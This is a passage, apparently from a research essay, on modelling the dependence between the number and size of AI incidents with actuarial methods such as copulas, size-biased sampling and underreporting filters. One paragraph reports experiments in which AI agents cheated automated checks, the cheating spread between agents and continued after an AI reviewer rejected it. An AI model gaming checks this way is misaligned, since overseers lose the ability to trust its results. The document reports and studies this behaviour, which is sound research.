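A safeguard that stops small harms but not large ones reduces the count and raises the average size of the remaining incidents. If a deployer has nine incidents of size 1 and one of size 20 each year, a filter that blocks eight of the small ones cuts the count by 80%, from ten to two, but total harm by only 28%, from 29 to 21. The average size rises from 2.9 to 10.5.

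The filter creates dependence only if some deployers use it and others don't, or if they introduce it at different times. Suppose counts are Poisson and independent of size, and every deployer then adopts the same filter at the same time. Count and size would still be independent, but there would be fewer incidents and a different distribution of sizes.

In the best measured case, an AI system reduced severe failures more than milder ones. The robotaxi company Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). AI safeguards could also have the opposite effect, because developers see common failures often enough to fix them but have little to learn from when a very harmful failure is rare.

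Those figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 78 airbag crashes where they would have had 435. Waymo therefore had about 4 serious-injury crashes for every 100 airbag crashes, compared with 13 for human drivers. In a dataset that included both, the group with fewer crashes per mile would also have less severe ones, which is positive dependence. The number of serious crashes is small, but an earlier analysis, Waymo (2026), found a similar gap, with 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury.

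Safeguards for AI agents may also focus on the largest losses, since human review costs money. Xu and colleagues propose intervening only when the loss avoided would exceed the cost of review. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, such controls reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, though the researchers assigned these losses by rule and did not use actual claims. A deployer with such controls might have nearly as many incidents as one without them, but fewer very large ones.

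### Incidents that lead to other incidents

One incident can also make others more likely. This makes incidents cluster, which raises the variance of the count, but it doesn't connect count with size unless large incidents set off more follow-up incidents than small ones do, or follow-up incidents differ in size from the first. If every initial incident has size 10 and some lead to two more of size 1, the average size is 10 for deployers with one incident and 4 for deployers with three, so the dependence is negative. If only large initial incidents set off others, and those are just as large, the dependence is positive.

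Good experimental evidence shows that misbehavior can spread between AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

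These experiments support clustering in the count, but they did not measure whether more harmful behavior spreads further, so the link with size remains open. One possible link is the time it takes to notice a failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that agents often fail silently: they still look healthy while producing plausible but wrong results. The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more separate errors the agent can make and the more later work can build on each one, which would make count and size rise together.

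A large incident can instead prevent further ones if the company responds by repairing or withdrawing its system, as in the first example. Sarabia and colleagues also mention insurance models in which the size of the next claim depends on the time since the last one. Something similar could happen with AI if a company tightens its controls after an incident and then lets them lapse over time.

Reporting can create dependence between claim count and claim size even when the underlying events have none. In *Does hunger for bonuses drive the dependence between claim frequency and severity?*, Park, Kim and Ahn (2018) show that drivers can cause this dependence by considering their future insurance discount when they decide which losses to claim for.

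## Models that let claim count and claim size depend on each other

*Bayesian CART models for aggregate claim modeling* (2024) identifies three main ways that actuaries model dependence between claim count and claim size. They can use a unit's claim count to predict the size of its claims, assume hidden causes that affect both, or join separate distributions of count and size with a function called a copula. Each approach includes independence as a special case, so an analyst can test whether the data support independence.

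### The count as an explanatory variable

Garrido and colleagues take a standard regression for the average claim size and add the claim count:

log E[average size | N] = xβ + θN

Here x contains explanatory variables such as the driver's age, β contains their coefficients, and θ measures the dependence. Each additional claim multiplies the expected average size by e^θ. Count and size are independent if θ is zero.

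To find the expected total loss, write μ for exp(xβ). A unit with n claims has an expected total of n × μ × e^(θn). If the count is Poisson with mean ν, averaging over all possible counts gives

E[S] = νμ × exp(ν(e^θ − 1) + θ).

The usual formula, νμ, therefore needs only one correction factor.

In the Canadian car-insurance data, Garrido and colleagues estimated θ at −0.14, so each additional claim lowered the expected average claim size by about 13%. The raw average also fell, from $4,757 for one claim to $4,121 for two and $3,600 for three. However, only 311 of the 799,877 observations had more than one claim. The paper reports a test statistic of −4.14, although dividing the estimate by its standard error gives −3.60, and either value is strong evidence against independence.

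Modeling the dependence changed the expected total loss by only 0.1% on average and by less than 2% for any group of drivers. The correction factor for a typical driver is about 0.87, but μ rises by almost exactly enough to cancel it. μ is the expected claim size at a count of zero, which the model has to extrapolate. Because 98% of drivers with a claim have only one, modeling the dependence can change their expected totals very little.

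This approach is easy to use because ordinary regression software can fit it. If sizes are gamma-distributed, the analyst also gets the same regression coefficients from individual sizes as from average sizes weighted by the count.

The exponential form can give an infinite expected total when counts vary a lot. For a negative binomial count with mean ν and shape parameter r, the expected total is finite only if e^θ is less than 1 + r/ν. Suppose AI deployers average ten incidents a year and r is 0.5, so that a few deployers have most of the incidents. The model's expected loss is then infinite if each additional incident raises the average size by 5% or more.

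### Shared random effects

Actuaries can write the shared random effects described earlier as two hidden multipliers for each unit, R1 for its claim rate and R2 for its claim sizes, both with a mean of 1:

N is Poisson with mean νR1

E[X | R2] = μR2

With the multipliers fixed, the expected total for a unit is νR1 × μR2, and averaging over all units gives

E[S] = νμ × (1 + Cov(R1, R2)).

The earlier example of two kinds of deployer has this structure. Half the deployers average one incident of size 10 and half average three of size 2, so ν is 2 and μ is 6. The count and size multipliers are 0.5 and 1.67 for the first kind and 1.5 and 0.33 for the second. Their covariance is −1/3, so the expected total is 2 × 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 8, as before.

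This model requires units that the analyst can follow over several periods. A deployer with five incidents in one year may have a high underlying rate or may have been unlucky, and data from more years help distinguish the two. Similarly, the analyst can estimate how much R2 varies only by comparing several incidents from the same deployer.

Actuaries can combine hidden multipliers with the count as an explanatory variable. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2020) do so in *Predictive Risk Analysis in Collective Risk Model*, using multipliers independent of each other. Their R2 makes the sizes of one policyholder's claims similar, but only the count coefficient links size to count. They used the model to compare past claim counts alone with past total losses as predictors of a policyholder's future losses. Past totals tend to work better when the sizes of one policyholder's claims depend strongly on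 each other, as they did in car insurance for local governments in Wisconsin.

If a deployer's incidents are larger specifically in the years when it has more of them, the cause is probably something that changes from year to year, such as a faulty software update. A lasting difference between deployers is more likely if the size of a deployer's incidents is as closely related to its counts in other years as to its count in the same year.

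### Copulas

A copula describes dependence in terms of percentiles. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution of count and size can be written as

F(n, x) = C(F_N(n), F_X(x))

where F(n, x) is the probability that the count is at most n and the size at most x, F_N and F_X are the separate distributions, and C is the copula. If count and size are independent, C(u, v) is simply u × v.

In a Gaussian copula, the dependence comes from a pair of normally distributed variables. To simulate a count and a size, an analyst would:

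1. draw two standard normal values with correlation ρ;
2. convert each value to its percentile;
3. find the count at the first percentile of the count distribution and the size at the second percentile of the size distribution.

The distribution of size for units with a given count follows from Sklar's formula. The probability that the count is exactly n and the size at most x is F(n, x) − F(n − 1, x). Dividing by the probability of that count gives

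P(X ≤ x | N = n) = [C(F_N(n), F_X(x)) − C(F_N(n − 1), F_X(x))] / P(N = n).

The Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern (FGM) copula makes this easy to calculate. Its formula is C(u, v) = uv[1 + θ(1 − u)(1 − v)], with θ between −1 and 1. If v is the percentile of x, the conditional probability becomes

v × [1 + θ(1 − v)(1 − F_N(n) − F_N(n − 1))].

Suppose half of all deployers have no incidents in a year, 30% have one and 20% have two, and θ is −1, the strongest negative dependence this copula allows. The probability that an incident is no larger than the median of F_X is then 57.5% for deployers with one incident and 70% for those with two. The model also assigns a probability of 37.5% to deployers with none, although they have no incident to measure.

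The size distribution F_X thus includes hypothetical incidents at units that had none. If count and size depend on each other, fitting F_X to the observed claims first would bias it, so Shi and Zhao estimate F_X and the copula together.

### Why the count leaves the copula partly undetermined

The data cannot determine the whole copula, because a claim count takes only whole-number values. If count and size were both continuous, the data could in principle determine all of it. For the motor policy with 0.1 Poisson claims a year, the count's distribution function F_N is 0.905 at zero claims, 0.995 at one and 0.9998 at two. The joint distribution uses the copula only at these and a few higher values of u. Two copulas can therefore differ everywhere below u = 0.905 and still produce the same distribution of claims.

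Claim sizes are also missing for policies with no claims. As a result, Shi and Zhao point out, no data can distinguish full independence from a model in which size depends on whether a policy has any claims but not on how many it has.

Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, argues that it causes serious inconsistencies and proposes a different construction for discrete data. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) cites Genest and Nešlehová's warning against interpreting the dependence in such copulas, but also researchers who see no major practical consequences. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) looks for conditions under which the data do determine a copula's parameters, and notes that researchers often ignore the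 problem.

The usual solution is to assume a family of copulas with a single parameter, such as the Gaussian. The data can then normally determine the parameter, but the choice of family determines the rest of the copula. This does little harm when predicting total losses, since copulas that agree on the possible counts make the same predictions. It's a bigger problem when reporting how strong the dependence is, or comparing its strength in two databases with different shares of units without incidents.

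### The average size or each individual size

Some copula models join the claim count to the average claim size, and others join it to each individual size. The spread of the average depends on the count even when the individual sizes do not. Oh and colleagues simulated 2,000 policies with this pattern in *On Copula-based Collective Risk Models* and concluded that no existing parametric copula family reproduces it accurately. A standard copula fitted to counts and averages could therefore give a misleading result even when count and size are independent.

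Modeling each claim's size avoids this problem but requires more parameters. Oh and colleagues use two correlations in a Gaussian copula, ρ1 between the count and each size and ρ2 between any two sizes from the same policy. If every size is closely related to the count, the sizes must also be related to each other, so ρ2 must be greater than ρ1² for the model to work with any number of claims.

Shi and Zhao need only one copula parameter because they assume that claim sizes are independent once the count is known. Blier-Wong objects that the sizes of claims on the same policy are typically positively dependent even when the count is known. Modeling this dependence in full is difficult because the copula has one dimension for the count and one for each claim. With ten claims, an unrestricted FGM copula has 2,036 parameters. To reduce this number, Blier-Wong assumes that all claims on a policy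 are interchangeable, so that one parameter links the count to every size and another links every pair of sizes.

### Gaussian, Gumbel and FGM copulas

Copula families differ in how strong a dependence they allow and in how they link extreme values. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, measures the strength of dependence on the same scale for all of them.

| Copula | Form | Dependence allowed | Extreme values |
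|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Correlation ρ between two normal variables | Positive or negative, of any strength | Very high values become independent in the limit |
| Gumbel | exp{−[(−ln u)^α + (−ln v)^α]^(1/α)}, with α at least 1 | Positive only, unless rotated | Very high values tend to occur together |
| FGM | uv[1 + θ(1 − u)(1 − v)] | Kendall's tau between −2/9 and 2/9 | Very high values become independent in the limit |

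Rotating a copula means replacing one percentile, u, with 1 − u, which turns positive dependence into negative.

Copulas with the same overall dependence can treat extremes differently. In a Gumbel copula with a Kendall's tau of 0.2, if one quantity is at an extremely high percentile, there is a 26% chance that the other is too. In a Gaussian copula with the same tau, that chance falls toward zero as the percentile rises. A Gumbel copula would therefore suit data on deployers if those with the most incidents also tended to have the very largest incidents.

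In Shi and Zhao's simulations, the choice among Gaussian, Gumbel and Clayton copulas had a visible but not substantial effect on the distribution of total losses. The simulated claim sizes followed a gamma distribution, which has a light tail, so the choice could matter more when sizes have heavy tails.

FGM copulas are the easiest to calculate with, but they can describe only weak dependence. Blier-Wong and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less in insurance, because insurers avoid risks with strong positive dependence. Their argument does not apply to AI incidents, because nobody selects deployers to keep their risks unrelated.

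### Property insurance in Wisconsin

Shi and Zhao tested their model on data from a fund that insures local government buildings in Wisconsin, such as courthouses, schools and fire stations, and their contents. They fitted it to 2,080 policy-years from 2009 and 2010, with 1,381 claims, and kept 1,017 policy-years from 2011 to test its predictions. About 68% of the policy-years from 2009 and 2010 had no claim, 19% had one and 13% had two or more.

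Policyholders with more claims tended to have smaller ones. With Poisson counts, gamma sizes and a Gaussian copula, the estimated association was −0.278 (standard error 0.022). Shi and Zhao then replaced the Poisson with a negative binomial that allowed for extra zeros and ones, and the gamma with a heavier-tailed distribution. These distributions fitted better, and the estimated association weakened by about a quarter, to −0.207 (standard error 0.032).

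Their final model also included the type of local government, the deductible, the amount of coverage, the cause of the loss and other explanatory variables. The association was then −0.303, with a standard error of 0.033, so these variables did not explain it. Shi and Zhao attribute the association to differences they could not observe. For example, some areas may have frequent but modest storms, while others have rare but severe ones.

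The dependence had the same sign in every copula they tried, but its strength varied. The table compares four models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better.

| Model | Kendall's tau | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 31,587 |
| Gaussian copula | −0.19 | 31,518 |
| Rotated Gumbel copula | −0.29 | 31,521 |
| Rotated Clayton copula | −0.08 | 31,523 |

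The three copulas fit almost equally well, and all fit far better than independence, but the strongest estimate of dependence is more than three times the weakest. Because 68% of policy-years have no claims, the choice of copula family, rather than the data, determines a large part of the copula.

Ignoring the dependence also distorted the estimated effects of other variables on claim size. Doubling the deductible was associated with claims about 7% larger in the independence model and about 18% larger in the copula model.

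Shi and Zhao compared the two models' predictions for 2011 in several ways:

- **Choosing policies:** They ranked policyholders by the standard deviation of their predicted loss relative to its mean, and checked whether keeping the lower-ranked ones would have been profitable. The score for this, a Gini index, was 33% for the copula model and 11% for the independence model.
- **Setting prices:** Measured against the premiums that the fund actually charged, the copula model's predictions scored 26 and the independence model's 16. The standard errors were 11 and 9, so this difference is weak evidence.
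- **Predicting losses:** Among policies with at least one claim, the copula model gave the better prediction of the total loss for 73%.
- **Setting capital:** The loss that the whole portfolio would exceed with a probability of 1% was $374 million in the copula model and $315 million in the independence model, a difference of 19%.

The capital result differs from the usual pattern, in which negative dependence shortens the tail of the total loss. That pattern applies when the separate distributions of count and size stay fixed. Shi and Zhao re-estimated both distributions along with the copula, and the new size distribution could easily outweigh the effect of the dependence.

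These capital figures also show a very heavy tail. In the copula model, the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is five times the loss with a 5% chance. A Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of about 1 has the same ratio and infinite variance. If the true tail is that heavy, the standard deviations used to rank policyholders have no stable value, which makes the 33% score somewhat doubtful.

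### Records that leave out small losses

Shi and Zhao extend their model to truncated data, in which losses below a deductible d never reach the insurer. Suppose a policy has n recorded losses, of sizes y1 to yn. Its true count could be any number m that is at least n, with the other m − n losses below the deductible. For each possible m, the model multiplies the probability of that count by the number of ways to choose which losses were recorded, the densities of the recorded sizes, and the probability that all the others were too small. Adding up over m gives

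Σ P(N = m) × (m choose n) × f(y1 | m) × ... × f(yn | m) × F(d | m)^(m − n)

where f(y | m) and F(d | m) are the density and distribution of size for policies with m losses.

Wrongly assuming independence biases only the size model when the data are complete, but it also biases the count model when the data are truncated. In a simulation with very strong positive dependence and a deductible that removed about a fifth of losses, the independence model overstated the claim rate of the baseline group by about 10%, while the full model recovered the true rate almost exactly. Shi and Zhao note that the bias does not disappear as the sample grows.

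The formula assumes a known deductible that does not change the underlying losses, so it would fail if drivers considered their claim record and future discount when deciding whether to report a loss. For an AI incident database, an analyst would have to replace F(d | m) with an estimate of the chance that an incident was left out.

### The sign differs from one dataset to another

Two studies of Massachusetts car insurance data from 2006 show that the sign of the association can depend on the method. Oh and colleagues fitted their Gaussian copula to data on a million policyholders and found a very weak negative association between the claim count and the size of each claim, −0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.031 to −0.005. Lee, Park and Ahn used the count as an explanatory variable for size and found a positive association.

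The sign may change partly because claim count and claim size rise together across the groups of drivers in the copula study. Drivers with less than three years' experience had 2.8 times as many claims as other adults, and their claims were 12% larger. Drivers in the riskiest territory had 58% more claims than those in the safest, and their claims were 34% larger. The −0.018 measures only the dependence that remains after the model accounts for these groups. A study that leaves out experience or territory could easily find positive dependence in the same data.

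In Singapore car insurance data from 1994 to 1998, policyholders who made more claims in a year had larger claims on average. But in a model that predicted average claim size from claim count, the coefficient on claim count changed sign when researchers added random effects for individual policyholders.

Results also conflict for cyberattacks, which are probably closer to AI incidents than car accidents are. Sun, Xu and Zhao (2021), in *Modeling Malicious Hacking Data Breach Risks*, modeled how often hackers breached individual companies' data and how severe the breaches were. They found positive dependence and described it with a Gumbel copula. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, attribute this to differences in security, because well-protected companies should suffer fewer and weaker attacks.

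*Frequency & Severity Modeling of Cyber Risk* (Ofori, 2024) instead found modest negative dependence among companies in finance, healthcare and technology, using a rotated Clayton copula. Its data came from public reports, which may omit some breaches. Even for hacking, the plausible theory that good security reduces both count and size evidently does not settle whether the dependence between them is positive or negative.

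The sign of the association for AI incidents therefore has to be measured, and any estimate should be reported with the differences between units that the model accounts for. A single estimate can also hide opposite patterns in different groups. Shi and Zhao assume that the association is the same for all policyholders. If the association for AI incidents were negative among hospitals and positive among chatbot companies, a model with one parameter for both could give an estimate near zero.

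### What an incident database can supply

All three approaches work best with many units observed over several periods, including those without incidents, and with a numerical size for each incident. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) provide only part of this data.

| Requirement | Why the models need it | What the AIID and AIM can supply |
|---|---|---|
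| Many units observed repeatedly | To separate lasting differences from chance | Entries that an analyst can group by company and year, but no list of all deployers |
| Units without incidents | To estimate the incident rate and the full count distribution | None |
| Numerical sizes | To estimate the size distribution and total loss | Dollar amounts, deaths or people affected in some entries; otherwise descriptions or ordered ratings |

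The main obstacle is that the AIID lacks data on systems without incidents and a measure of exposure. Shi and Zhao had about 1,416 policy-years without a claim, and they used each policyholder's coverage as a measure of exposure. The AIID does have enough entries to compare with the Wisconsin study, at 1,600 to 1,700 against 1,381 claims.

The spread of entries across companies also matters, because a company with one entry provides less information about dependence than several companies with different counts. About 260 of the Wisconsin policy-years had two or more claims. With a tenth as much data, the standard error of the association would rise from 0.033 to about 0.10, and an estimate of −0.2 would be only two standard errors from zero. An association as weak as the one in Massachusetts would be undetectable.

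An analyst can still study whether count and size depend on each other among companies with at least one entry. In the regression by Garrido and colleagues, only units with claims contribute to the estimate of θ. Oh and colleagues also model positive counts separately, and assume that whether a policyholder has any claims is independent of claim size. Either method could test whether companies with more entries tend to have larger incidents, but not estimate how many incidents a typical deployer has. The analyst would also need to allow for company size, because a chatbot with more users is likely to have more incidents and may harm more people in each.

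For entries with only an ordered rating, the simplest option is the ordered regression described earlier. Shi and Zhao note that a copula can also handle sizes that are not continuous. But with five levels of harm, both size and count would take only a few values, so the data would determine even less of the copula.

Data on company-years without incidents would have to come from outside the database, for example from a register of companies licensed to operate driverless cars. If a company on the register had no entry in the database for a given year, that year could be counted as having zero incidents only if the database reliably recorded the company's incidents.

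## Why pooled incident records misstate the typical harm

The average harm across all entries in an AI incident database could misstate how harmful a typical deployer's incidents are, even if the database contained every incident, because deployers with many incidents supply more of the entries.

Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Here "size" means the number of incidents a deployer has, not the harm those incidents cause. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) describes a survey that dials random telephone numbers and asks how many lines each home has. A home with three lines is three times as likely to be called as a home with one, and a home with no line is never called.

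The same weighting applies to incidents. If a share P(N = n) of deployers have n incidents, those deployers account for a share n × P(N = n) / E[N] of all incidents. The formulas in *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) imply that the deployer behind a randomly chosen incident has on average E[N] + Var(N)/E[N] incidents. In the earlier example, where half of all deployers average one incident of size 10 and half average three of size 2, the mean count is 2 and the variance is 3, so the deployer behind a randomly chosen incident has on average 2 + 3/2 = 3.5 incidents.

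### What the pooled claims measure

In the July 2026 paper on severity estimation, Blier-Wong shows what this does to claim sizes. Let F(x | n) be the probability that a claim is no larger than x on a policy with n claims. As an insurer adds more policies, the distribution of all its observed claims approaches

F_Y(x) = Σ [n × P(N = n) / E[N]] × F(x | n), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, ...

where Y is the size of a claim picked at random from the whole pool. A policy with four claims has four times the weight of a policy with one, and a policy without claims has none.

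The proof uses the law of large numbers twice. The share of pooled claims no larger than x is the number of such claims divided by the number of all claims. Dividing both numbers by the number of policies turns them into averages per policy. As the number of policies grows, the average number of claims per policy approaches E[N]. A policy with n claims has on average n × F(x | n) claims no larger than x, so the average number of such claims per policy approaches the sum over n of n × P(N = n) × F(x | n). Dividing this sum by E[N] gives the formula above. The proof requires E[N] to be finite, and the formula also assumes that the order of a policy's claims is unrelated to their sizes.

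The weights make no difference if size is independent of count, because F(x | n) is then the same for every n, or if every policy has the same number of claims. Otherwise the pooled distribution generally differs from the distribution across policies, and collecting more data makes the estimate more precise without removing that difference.

The example with two kinds of deployer has three different averages:

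| Average harm per incident | Weight of each deployer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents pooled | Its number of incidents | 4 |
| Deployers with at least one incident | Equal | 5.2 |
| All deployers | Equal | 6 |

The middle value differs from the last because 37% of the deployers whose incidents are large have no incidents in a given year, compared with 5% of the other deployers.

### A simulated portfolio of one million policies

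Blier-Wong simulated one million policies with Poisson claim counts averaging 0.5 and exponentially distributed claim sizes averaging 100. Count and size had a rank correlation of 0.24. An analyst who fitted the size distribution to the pooled claims would overestimate the mean size by roughly 25%.

The paper's formulas also give the mean size at each count, which makes it possible to trace where the 25% comes from:

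| Claims on the policy | Share of policies | Share of claims | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% | 86 (hypothetical) |
| 1 | 30% | 61% | 119 |
| 2 | 8% | 30% | 132 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 9% | 135 |

Weighting these means by the share of policies gives an average of 100, and weighting them by the share of claims gives 124. Giving equal weight to every policy with at least one claim gives 122. Leaving out policies without claims therefore accounts for almost all of the gap, and counting policies with several claims more than once accounts for the rest.

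That makes the 25% harder to interpret, because the "true" mean of 100 includes claims that never happened. Biostatisticians have debated a similar problem, which they call "informative cluster size". For example, patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones, so the average over all teeth differs from the average over patients. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas distinguish measurements that someone failed to take from those that could not exist, such as the health of a lost tooth. In *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (2014), they ask what it would mean to model people's cognitive function after death.

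An insurer needs to know how large a claim-free policy's first claim would be, and a regulator could reasonably ask how severe the first incident would be at a hospital whose AI system has not yet caused harm. But an insurer cannot work this out from one year's claims, because the figure of 86 depends on the choice of copula.

### The proposed correction

Since the pooled claims follow F_Y, Blier-Wong proposes fitting F_Y to them and working back to the size distribution across policies, F_X. For the copula in the simulation, the density of the pooled claims is

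f_Y(x) = f_X(x) × [1 + θκ(1 − 2F_X(x))]

where θ is the dependence parameter and κ depends only on the distribution of counts. In the simulation θ was 0.72 and κ about −0.67. The smallest claims are therefore about half as common in the pool as under F_X, and the largest about 1.5 times as common.

The estimator chooses the parameters that maximize

Σ log P(N_i) + Σ Σ log f_Y(X_ij)

where N_i is the number of claims on policy i and X_ij is the size of its j-th claim. Statisticians call this a composite likelihood, because it combines simple parts of the model instead of using the full joint distribution of a policy's claims. It treats the claims on one policy as if they were independent. This makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. The usual standard errors would be wrong, however, so Blier-Wong first adds up each policy's contributions and then measures how much these sums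 vary from policy to policy. The policy, not the claim, is the sampling unit.

Two sets of simulations tested the method, both with gamma-distributed sizes:

- **Bias:** With 10,000 policies averaging two claims each, fitting the pooled claims directly gave errors in the gamma shape parameter of between −0.07 and +0.21, depending on the dependence. The true value was 2. The composite likelihood's error never exceeded 0.004. The bias of the direct fit shrank as policies had more claims, but not as the portfolio grew.
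- **Coverage:** With standard errors calculated by policy, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% to 98% of simulations. When the standard errors for θ treated claims as independent, coverage fell to 84% for policies averaging ten claims, because the standard errors were 28% too small.

These results are good, but the simulated data came from the same family of models that the estimator assumes. The assumption matters because the formula for f_Y uses θ only to change the shape of the size distribution. If F_X could take any shape, it could match the pooled claims perfectly with θ set to zero. Blier-Wong also describes a stepwise version that relates each claim's size to its policy's count. It would be safer for incident data, where nobody knows the true shape of the size distribution, although it still relies on the copula for units without incidents.

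### Why the expected total is still correct

Pooling does not bias the expected total loss. For any set of records,

total harm / deployers = (incidents / deployers) × (total harm / incidents).

Because E[Y] is the pooled average, E[S] = E[N] × E[Y] holds whether or not count and size are independent. In the example with two kinds of deployer, using the average over deployers instead would give 2 × 6 = 12, 50% above the correct total of 8.

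In Blier-Wong's simulations, the direct fit and the composite likelihood estimated the expected total equally well, each with a median error of 0.42% at 10,000 policies. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the size distribution is correct. A model can closely match total losses and still give the wrong probability of a very large claim or, as in the earlier example, the wrong variance of the total.

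The right average depends on the question. The pooled average describes a typical incident and gives the correct total, so it suits a government that wants to estimate harm across a country. A hospital that wants to know how bad its own first incident might be needs an average over deployers, preferably other hospitals.

### A few companies supply many of the entries

Applying this result to AI incident databases means extrapolating from insurance, but AI incidents are spread very unevenly across companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. It matched 1,901 of these to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents.

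Five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents, averaging about 290 each. The other 140 companies averaged about three each. In a pooled average of harm, the five companies would have 76% of the weight. If all 145 companies counted equally, the five would have 3%.

The concentration is lower across all incidents, since the five companies' matched incidents make up only about 16% of the 9,001. Agarwal and Nene found similar concentration in the AIID in May 2024, where the six most frequent named deployers, led by Tesla with 39 incidents, accounted for at most 24% of 657 incidents. Much of the difference comes from incidents with no identifiable company behind them. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use.

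Pooling biases the estimate of typical harm only if the companies with many incidents also have unusually large or small ones. This is likely, since a Tesla crash can kill someone, while a misleading image in Google Search usually does far less damage. The mix of companies also changes over time. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at system failures of a type that the company involved had mentioned in its SEC filings. All 36 from 2016 to 2019 involved Tesla, but of the 307 from 2024 to 2026, 165 involved Alphabet and 56 Tesla. Average harm in such a pool could fall sharply even if neither company's incidents became less severe.

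A simple check is to calculate the average harm twice, first weighting every incident equally and then every company equally. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* recommends this kind of comparison for medical trials because no formal test exists. If harm is rated on an ordered scale, such as MIT's, the analyst can compare the share of incidents rated severe or worse instead. A large difference would suggest that count and size are related. Bias is still possible if the difference is small, because both calculations leave out companies without incidents. In the simulation of one million policies, the two averages were 124 and 122, while the mean across all policies was 100.

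The concentration also makes any average less certain than it would be with the same number of independent incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incidents are not independent because a single product can generate many of them. In the extreme case where all incidents from the same company were equally severe, the 1,901 matched incidents would provide no more information about average harm than nine equally weighted companies.

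Calculating standard errors by company helps only if no company is too large. *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026) gives a benchmark for the usual methods, which is that the square of the largest group's size, divided by the total number of observations, should approach zero as the data grow. For the matched incidents, this ratio is at least 44. Blier-Wong's coverage results are for at least 2,000 policies with similar expected counts, so they are weak evidence of good coverage for 145 companies dominated by five.

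### The list of deployers that a correction would need

Incident records, however detailed, cannot show how many deployers had no incidents. Suppose every hospital has either one incident or none. Every incident in the database then comes from a hospital with exactly one incident, whether 10% or 90% of hospitals have one. Arratia and colleagues make the general point that distributions differing only in their share of zeros become identical after size-biased sampling.

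An outside register, like the one of driverless-car companies mentioned earlier, would therefore have to list everyone who used a given kind of AI system during the period. The 328 companies whose filings Allmendinger and colleagues collected do not form such a list, because the study included only companies with at least one incident. It also excluded companies that did not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

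The list should record when and how much each deployer used the system, along with any characteristics likely to affect incident size, such as the deployer's industry. With this information, the analyst may not need a copula. If the list showed that half of all deployers were of the kind with incidents of size 10 and half were of the kind with incidents of size 2, the average over deployers would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. This works because size does not depend on count within either kind. With real data, the analyst would have to check that assumption for each industry.

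Each incident must also be linked to a deployer on the list, which requires the names of subsidiaries and brands, and a rule for incidents that involve several companies. If a hospital's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model, the weights and the average depend on whether the incident is counted under the hospital or OpenAI. For many entries neither choice is possible, since MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown for almost half of the AIID's incidents. Treating these incidents as if they all came from one very large company would be wrong, and dropping them would remove much of the deliberate misuse from the data.

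## Incidents that are never recorded

The pooling problem would arise even in a complete database. Real databases also miss most incidents, and the ones they miss are not a random sample. The simplest case to analyze is a fixed reporting filter, where the probability of recording an incident of a given size and kind stays the same over time.

### Six stages between an incident and an entry

In their appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six stages:

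1. **Detection:** The harm occurs in a form that someone could notice.
2. **Attribution:** Someone recognizes it as a failure of AI.
3. **Recording:** Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** The database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An incident has to pass all six stages to become an entry, so its inclusion probability is the product of its chances at each stage. An incident with a 90% chance at each stage has an inclusion probability of 53%, compared with 1.6% for an incident with a 50% chance at each. A moderate disadvantage at every stage therefore makes an incident 34 times less likely to appear.

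Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is the most likely to be recorded. Examples are a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, or a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and forces the company to respond. Algorithmic bias that ends up in court has a moderate chance of being recorded. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

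A credit-scoring model could do more harm in total than a viral chatbot reply and still be less likely to be recorded. An incident's probability of inclusion therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as its size, and it does not always rise with size.

The recording rate can also be extremely low. In the earlier case of chatbots and self-harm, the AIID has about one individual case for every 800,000 estimated harmful conversations. The rate must be far higher for the few conversations that led to physical harm, because those make the news. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a lower bound on harm, and at these rates the bound hardly affects their results.

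### What a fixed filter does to count and size

Suppose a deployer has N incidents in a year, with sizes that are independent of N and of each other and have density f(x). Each incident of size x becomes a separate entry with probability p(x), whatever happens to the others. The average inclusion probability, q, is

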